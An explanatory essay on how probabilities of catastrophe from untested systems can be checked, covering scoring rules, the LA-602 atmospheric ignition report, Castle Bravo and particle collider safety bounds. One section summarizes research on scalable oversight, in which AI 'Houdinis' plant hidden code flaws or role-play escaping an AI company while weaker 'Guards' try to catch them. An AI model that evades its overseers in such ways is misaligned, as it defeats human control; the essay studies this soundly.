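# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from systems that have never been built

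## What it would mean to check a probability of catastrophe

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. As far as the public knows, none exists, but AI researchers, forecasters and AI companies still estimate the probability that one would cause a catastrophe. Some of them define a catastrophe as a million deaths, others as human extinction. If one person puts the probability at 10% and another at one in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, and a government would have reason to act very differently depending on which it accepted. Checking these estimates requires knowing what could show either one to be wrong.

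For many machines, an estimated probability of failure is easy to check against records. Nuclear power plants keep emergency diesel generators in case they lose outside power, and operators record how often the generators fail when called on. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the industry-wide count as 214 failures in 75,452 trials, or about 0.28%. These data would rule out a claimed failure rate of 5%. Validation ordinarily means checking an estimate in this way, against evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. No such record exists for a superintelligence, and the first difficulty is saying what "probability" means in its case.

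### Frequencies and credences

The generator figure is a frequency, a proportion of actual cases. Some philosophers and statisticians have held that probability is nothing more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that, on this view, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed only once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Frequentists can appeal instead to the proportion of heads in an imaginary endless series of tosses, but nobody can observe that series, and for the first superintelligence it is hard even to say what would count as a repetition.

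A figure of 10% for superintelligence is therefore a credence, or someone's degree of belief. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and people must revise them by a fixed rule when they learn something new. Orthodox Bayesians, who treat all probabilities as degrees of belief, require nothing more. By their standard, 10% and one in a million are equally acceptable if each is consistent with the other beliefs of the person who holds it. Consistency is not enough to distinguish good credences from bad ones, so checking them requires a further standard that ties them to the world.

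Engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents draw a related line between uncertainty about chance events and uncertainty about how well they understand the system. They call the former aleatory and the latter epistemic. How many times a particular safety valve will open before it fails is a matter of chance, and further study of valves will not remove it. The valve's true failure rate is a matter of knowledge, and more testing will pin it down. Both go into a single stated probability. Write f for the chance of catastrophe on one trial, and π(f) for the weight that a person gives to each possible value of f. The person's credence is then the average

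P(catastrophe) = ∫ f π(f) df.

Two people can both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% while holding different views. One is sure that f is 0.1, and the other thinks there is one chance in ten that catastrophe is certain and nine in ten that it is impossible. The result of a single trial would not favor either view. The first person thinks luck will decide the outcome, while the second thinks the answer is already fixed and that research could find it. Much of the argument about superintelligence involves the second kind of uncertainty, since it concerns whether a certain kind of system would be dangerous at all.

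NRC guidance on reactor risk studies divides epistemic uncertainty further. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input values, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model represents the real plant well enough, and completeness uncertainty concerns accidents that the analysts left out, including ones they never thought of. Analysts can sometimes measure model uncertainty by experiment, as in the NRC lecture's example of a formula for how fast fire travels along electrical cables. Comparison with test fires suggested that real fires spread about 15 times faster than the formula predicted, with a 90% range of roughly 4 to 57 times. Nobody can yet run such a test on a superintelligence. Most of the doubt about any estimate of the risk from one concerns the model and what it omits, so more data on the inputs would not reduce that doubt.

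### Calibration and scoring rules

The most natural standard for a credence is how often things given that credence happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and things given 70% happen about seven times in ten. Frank Ramsey, an early theorist of subjective probability, similarly held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Calibration tests credences against what happens, but it needs many forecasts. It describes a habit of judgment, so a single forecast of 10% is neither well nor badly calibrated.

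Calibration is also too easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists therefore wanted a single grade that would reward both honest forecasts and the ability to distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau supplied one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he explained that forecasters had been predicting whatever would score well under the existing grades instead of what they believed.

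A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what actually happened).

Lower is better for both. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubled the score. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who varied the probabilities scored 0.19 on the original scale, while one who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

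Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the property that makes these formulas useful. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

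which is smallest when p = q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the price of the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no choice of p can reduce it. To compare two forecasters, one averages their scores over the same set of events and prefers the lower average.

Credences about events that happen only once, such as a particular election or war, can carry real information, and scoring them in bulk can reveal it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, took 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions about world politics, rounded them to coarser values and scored them again. Accuracy fell, which would not have happened if the finer distinctions had been noise. Such results from forecasting tournaments are later evidence against John Maynard Keynes's view that for deeply uncertain matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability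 whatsoever".

Such tests have limited resolution, however. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report results consistent with the best forecasters reliably distinguishing at least 12 levels of probability between 0 and 100%. On a scale with 12 equal steps, one in a thousand and one in a million fall within the same step.

### What a single outcome can show

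Now take two forecasters and one event. The first gives a catastrophe a probability of 1%, the second 10%. Someone builds the system and no catastrophe follows. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favors the first by a likelihood ratio of

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put about 52% on the first and 48% on the second. Scoring rules provide no more information from the event, since the two logarithmic scores differ by the logarithm of 1.1.

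When the probabilities are smaller, a safe outcome provides almost no evidence about which forecaster is right. If one forecaster says one in a thousand and the other says one in a million, the likelihood ratio after a safe outcome is 0.999999/0.999, or about 1.001, and an observer who started at 50% moves to about 50.025%. Repeated trials would help if they were available. It would take 32 independent trials without a catastrophe to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1 when the estimates are 1% and 10%, and about 3,000 when they are one in a million and one in a thousand.

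A catastrophe would be far more informative than a safe outcome. It would favor a forecaster who said 10% over one who said 1% by ten to one, and a forecaster who said one in a thousand over one who said one in a million by a thousand to one. The choice of scoring rule would still matter. The last two forecasters would have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores (using natural logarithms) would be 6.9 and 13.8. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The difference between rules is large for estimates of very rare events.

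If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any record of extinction forecasts that a person reads will therefore contain only cases in which extinction did not happen, regardless of which forecaster was more accurate.

Forecasts of US presidential elections are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because elections recur on a fixed schedule and people are still there to count the votes whoever wins. A catastrophe may offer neither advantage. Even for elections, outcomes accumulate slowly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagined a perfectly calibrated forecaster in a world where the favorite's true chance of winning is always 89%. This forecaster would need seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips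 a coin. To have the same chance of beating a competitor who always forecasts 85%, the forecaster would need 2,588 years.

### Reference classes

When an event has no record of its own, forecasters often place it in a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble it, and take the frequency in that class as a starting point. Insurers do this with a customer's age and health. But every event belongs to many classes, and their frequencies can differ. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a standard example about a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Judged only as a spectator, Alfred has a 99% chance of having got in without paying. But he is also a former boy scout, and only one in ten of the scouts failed to pay. He is also Canadian, and one in three of the Canadians failed to pay. He is the only Canadian scout, so the class that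 fits him best contains no one else to count.

Superintelligence poses the same problem as Alfred's case, but with less data. One could class it with new technologies, few of which have killed a million people, or with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, which have often gone badly for the latter. A third class is past predictions of the end of the world, and every one that has come due was false. Each choice is defensible, but they lead to very different numbers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the choice of class, and the resulting frequency adds little independent support.

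Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models give very different chances of readmission for a large group of patients. An analyst can count how many of those patients return and find that at least one model was inaccurate. This is impossible with a single patient, and both models may remain equally well supported. Forecasts about the first superintelligence have the same limitation because they concern a single case.

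### Indirect checks

Observing the outcome can therefore do little to validate a probability of catastrophe from superintelligence. Four indirect checks remain: the same method's record on other systems, agreement between independent methods, the accuracy of the same model's short-range predictions, and scrutiny of the argument.

A method's past estimates provide some evidence of its accuracy if people later ran the systems long enough to see failures. That evidence is stronger when those systems resemble the new one. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in forecasting sports or Congressional races is much evidence of skill at forecasting presidential races, because a model that works in one setting may fail in another. Existing machines differ from a superintelligence much more than these forecasting settings differ from each other.

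Agreement between methods supports their estimates only if each method could have gone wrong without the others. Two analysts who start from the same papers and assumptions will tend to agree whether or not they are right. Wide disagreement can be more useful. If two methods draw on the same evidence and their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, at least one is almost certainly using it badly, although the gap does not show which.

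Short-range predictions offer the nearest thing to a direct test. A theory of why superintelligence would be dangerous may also have implications for the AI systems of next year, and people can score those. The theory earns credit over a rival only where the two predict different things, which follows from the likelihood ratio above. Nor do many predictions always amount to much evidence. Grimmer and colleagues consider a forecaster who calls N states in each of T elections, with errors that have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between states in the same year. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

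σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding more states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Similarly, we would learn little more from a hundred questions about AI that all depend on the same trend than from a handful of them.

Reviewers can check the argument behind an estimate without observing any outcomes. The engineering standard for reactor risk studies requires peer review, in which other specialists look for faulty assumptions and accidents the study left out. Such review can expose a bad estimate, but it is much less effective for choosing between two plausible ones, as Grimmer and colleagues found in the disputes among election forecasters. It also leaves some chance of argument failure, meaning that the reasoning is unsound in a way the reviewers missed.

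Since the 1940s, people have estimated the dangers of systems that were then untested or barely tested, from the first atomic bomb to the AI models of 2026. Each of the nine cases below tests one or more of these checks.

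## The first atomic bomb and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before, so the group could only answer the question by calculation.

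J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to consult Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Compton later recalled that they both saw a need for more experiments. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked out whether nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse and found it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe recounted this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and said the danger never crossed his mind at the first test, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. But Bethe was recalling events from nearly half a century earlier. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured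 how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time of the test, so physicists could not rule out ignition.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known calculation dates from the year after the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its number, LA-602. They reduced the problem to a comparison of two rates. Very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses energy as radiation. Because the surrounding air is transparent to this radiation, the lost energy escapes without heating anything nearby. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so they calculated a "safety factor":

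safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain.

As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ N ⟨σv⟩ Q,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter and Q is the energy from one fusion. The term ⟨σv⟩ is an average over collisions at a given temperature. It multiplies the speed v at which two nuclei approach by the cross section σ, the effective size of the target that one presents to the other. With no measurements of σ, the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was uncertain. They set σ at 2 barns, roughly the geometric size of the nuclei, which amounts to assuming that every sufficiently energetic collision ends in fusion. They also credited every fusion with 17.7 million electron-volts (MeV), although many would release less.

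The loss comes mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and this balance determines the rate of loss.

At lower temperatures the energy loss is thousands of times the gain. This ratio, the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 when the nuclei are at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a small margin for a calculation about the survival of all life. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, calls it "quite a close call".

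A much larger margin came from the difficulty of heating enough air to the required temperature. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 meters through air, so they would escape a smaller fireball before they could keep it hot. By the essay's estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of heating a sphere of that radius to the required temperature by a factor of about 100 million. In a volume that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy to passing light, which would raise the safety factor further.

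Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still left open a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might spread enough radioactive contamination to be catastrophic worldwide. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". Exaggerated inputs could not make up for a process missing from the model. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the report did not consider one such process, in which neutrons from the bomb itself turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

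Physicists later checked the most important assumption. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that fusion was less likely than the 2-barn assumption implied. The measurement could have shown that the assumption was too low, so it is much better evidence than the atmosphere's survival of a single test in 1945.

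### Compton's three in a million

The figure most people associate with this episode, about three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. It does not appear in LA-602. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had proved to be higher than that, and added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

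Buck's account contains two numbers, the highest probability of catastrophe Compton would tolerate and a calculated probability just below it. Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the second number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies. Converting it to a probability requires knowing how likely the calculation was to be wrong by that much, which LA-602 did not address.

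In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for alarm. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, because Compton never corrected the article, though he had only three years to do so before he died in 1962.

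Three in a million was most plausibly a limit on tolerable risk. One senior scientist may have thought that risk acceptable during a war against Nazi Germany, but the figure is not evidence of how great the danger was. Later writers have also misreported it. Both Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) give it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. A 2025 paper co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark gives three in 100,000, which is ten times larger than Buck's. Because there is no calculation to consult, readers can catch such errors only by going back to Buck.

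Bethe objected to the use of any probability. In his reply to Dudley he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Just after the war he had been more cautious, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The Oak Ridge measurements gave him some grounds for the stronger claim. If the physics is right, Bethe was correct that the chance of ignition on any one test is zero. But one can still assign a small probability to the physics being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a proof of impossibility is only as reliable as its theory, model and calculations.

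### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos made a serious error in a different calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States conducted Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Press reports from that spring, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, put the yield at about 14 megatons against an expected 4 to 6, and said instruments could not record the full effects. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

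The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. The designers wanted this reaction because tritium fuses easily. They assumed that the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons break lithium-7 apart, which yields tritium and another neutron. The additional tritium fused, and the additional neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. The designers' general theory of nuclear reactions was sound, but they had left an important reaction out of the model.

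Bravo's yield was between two and four times the prediction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from nitrogen fusion by that much, the gain would have exceeded the loss at the highest temperatures, eliminating the margin of 1.6 but not the larger one. Bravo released about 750 times as much energy as Trinity, but even if all of that energy had gone into heating the air, it would have been too small to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of more than a thousand.

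The calculations also had different aims. The Bravo designers wanted the most accurate estimate of the yield, so an omission could make their figure too high or too low. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper bound on the danger, so they chose inputs that would overstate it. Such a bound can hold despite many mistakes, provided that no important process is missing.

The LA-602 and Bravo calculations, one right and one wrong, are too few to show how often the laboratory made such errors. If both came from a single process with a fixed chance of error, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1% to 99%. The two cases also weren't picked at random. People still discuss LA-602 because it concerned the end of the world, and Bravo because it went badly wrong. Los Alamos predicted the yields of many other bombs, and the full list would show how accurate such predictions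 usually were. It would be much less useful for estimating how often physicists overlook a way to destroy the atmosphere. Bravo does establish that expert physicists, working on a problem they knew well, could leave out a reaction that more than doubled the yield.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on each AI company to calculate the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligence, a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He hoped that a consensus among the companies would create the political will for international safety rules. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the proposal, calls this probability the Compton constant.

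Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise stronger ones that they do not. Engels and colleagues studied it through four games between language models. In each, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", for example by finding a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put into a computer program. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

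and G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini at that game. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

They next considered a theoretical chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities and looked for the number of links that gave the highest overall chance of success. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in the most favorable game, a debate before a judge, and 9.4% in the least favorable, a role-played escape from an AI company. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the debate result is less encouraging than it looks.

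The Guardian reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper does not give a value for the Compton constant. It proposes that researchers estimate one later by applying the same method to more realistic tests.

Such an estimate would assume that the strong system is trying to escape, because the researchers instruct every Houdini to behave as an adversary. It would also assume that the lines fitted to existing models hold for much stronger ones. The multiplication treats the checks as independent, although a deception that fools one overseer may well fool the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. If several companies arrived at the same number by accepting all these assumptions, their agreement would add little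 evidence.

If each new system brings the same probability p of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after k systems is (1 − p)^k. That chance falls below one half after seven systems if p is 10%, and after about 231,000 if p is three in a million.

LA-602 had advantages that estimates of the Compton constant lack. Air contains only a few kinds of nuclei, so the physicists could list the reactions that might release enough energy to matter. Ignition also required one definite condition, that energy gain exceed energy loss. The physicists knew which values of each input would make ignition more likely, and even with those values the reaction died out in their calculations.

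No comparable bound has won acceptance for superintelligence. Nobody has a complete list of the ways one might escape control, or a quantity like energy that limits them all. It is also unclear which assumptions are pessimistic. In the debate game, more capable models made better Guards but no better Houdinis, while in the game about hidden flaws, greater capability helped Houdinis more than Guards. Assuming the worst, that a system wants to escape and can outwit any overseer, amounts to assuming a 100% probability of losing control. Any lower figure requires an argument that some of these assumptions are too pessimistic, and experts disagree about whether they are.

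The inputs are also harder to measure for AI. Physicists at Oak Ridge could test the assumption about nitrogen without exploding a bomb, because the nuclei in their accelerator were identical to those in the atmosphere. AI researchers can measure how well today's models supervise one another, but they must extrapolate from those results to a system far more capable than any they have tested.

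## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

In 1999 physicists again had to say whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York City, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In 2008 CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly collides protons, at higher energies.

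Critics feared that a collision might produce a black hole that would swallow the planet. They also feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 meters in radius. The third fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

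A panel of four physicists reviewed these fears for RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all of them. One panel member, Frank Wilczek, had helped to start the worry about strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the collider disputes, traces that worry to a comment a physicist made to calm fears about black holes.

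### Collisions that nature has already made

The reassurance rested partly on theory and partly on cosmic rays, fast nuclei that constantly strike the Earth from space. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared cosmic-ray collisions with those at the LHC, where each of the two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the life of the experiments. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit it with at least as much collision energy. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's program about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

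The comparison assumes that natural and artificial collisions are alike, but the particles they create can move at very different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates flies onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head on, and a new particle may be left almost stationary. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, explained that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, while a slower one might survive, come to rest and start consuming matter. So the Moon could have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if RHIC were dangerous.

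Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural collisions that resembled RHIC's. In deep space, two cosmic rays occasionally meet head on with nearly equal energies. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in explosions like supernovae. Let p be the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. By their estimate, a star like the Sun would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and they took 10 billion years as the relevant period, so strangelets would destroy

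(25 billion × 10¹⁶ × p) / 10 billion years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars per year.

Fewer than five stars per thousand years explode as supernovae in such a galaxy. Astronomers would have noticed if a completely new kind of explosion had added another 2.5 per thousand years, so p is below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which puts the annual risk below two in a billion.

### What the bound left out

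Two in a billion is an upper bound, the largest risk consistent with the supernova record given the assumptions, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent made this distinction in the 2003 paper that examined Compton's figure, and argued that people who rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would accept a risk that large. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound comes to two in 100 million. Multiplying that by a population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, though De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

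The physicists also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound of two in a billion per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review called bounds as weak as one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiment based partly on the original version.

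*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes a different flaw, which lies in treating Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would look back on an unbroken history. Observers are therefore certain to find that their planet has survived, whether the danger is large or small, so Earth's survival has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about the size of the danger.

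This problem, known as observer selection, does not affect every cosmic-ray argument. If strangelets were destroying distant stars, people on Earth would survive to see the explosions, so the supernova bound is not biased. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out because it would travel at the speed of light and give no warning, so every surviving observer would see an intact sky.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to bound the risk that a collider triggers vacuum decay. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached their part of the universe. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t, multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before a region is destroyed, and found that τ must exceed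 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They then applied the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural triggers would outnumber those from colliders by at least 1,000 to one, which gave an upper bound of one in a trillion on the annual risk from accelerators.

Kent replied that the repair also contained an error. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* explains that if disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time after it forms does not depend on when it formed. Multiplying by e^(−t/τ) is justified only for disasters that could also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would do this, but strangelets and black holes generally would not. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the method only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. On its most cautious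 assumptions, the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only 10, which would weaken the bound to one in 10 billion.

### The argument-failure formula

None of these bounds included the chance that the reasoning behind it was wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had warned that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Ord and colleagues turned this warning into a formula. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs, and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

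P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Calculating the overall probability of catastrophe also requires P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. The total risk is just over that, about a thousand times the reported figure. If a catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

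Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. Astronomers who estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth need a theory of gravity. They use it to build a model, which specifies where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other planets matter. Then they do the calculation. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

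P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on its loss of heat, was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

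To estimate how common such failures are, Ord and colleagues gathered error rates from other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. Ord and colleagues judged from these figures that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in a simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable".

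These rates come from work very unlike a physics safety report, and they count many errors that changed nothing important. The rate of errors serious enough to overturn a safety conclusion is unknown. But collider physicists and their critics do make simple mistakes. Kent's paper on the flawed bounds mistakenly doubled one of them, and the error went uncorrected for 12 years, until the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked about it. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a worse mistake. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC exploded during a test because its designers had missed what the head of the responsible laboratory called a "very simple balance of forces", which four engineering reviews had also missed.

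Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. By Ord and colleagues' count, Dar and colleagues needed around 30 steps to reach their bound of two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the bound, but that depends on P(X|not A). The added risk is 0.3% multiplied by P(X|not A), so it exceeds two in a billion only if P(X|not A) is above about 7 in 10 million. Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values at most steps, so their conclusion could survive many mistakes. There are also separate theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist. But models of strange matter differ widely in their predictions, and it is hard to justify a figure as low as 7 in 10 million.

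### Backup arguments at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety argument about black holes had already failed once. Johnson recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report concluded that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but no experiment has detected. In 2004 a prominent theorist questioned that prediction, and CERN commissioned new work.

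Giddings and Mangano (2008) made a much stronger argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They reviewed the reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, then asked what would happen if those reasons were all wrong. A stable black hole made by colliding quarks would usually have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made many of these, and their charge would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. Only black holes that lost their charge could have passed through harmlessly. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge but fail to evaporate. Charge loss and evaporation follow from similar quantum principles, and nobody has a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge without evaporating.

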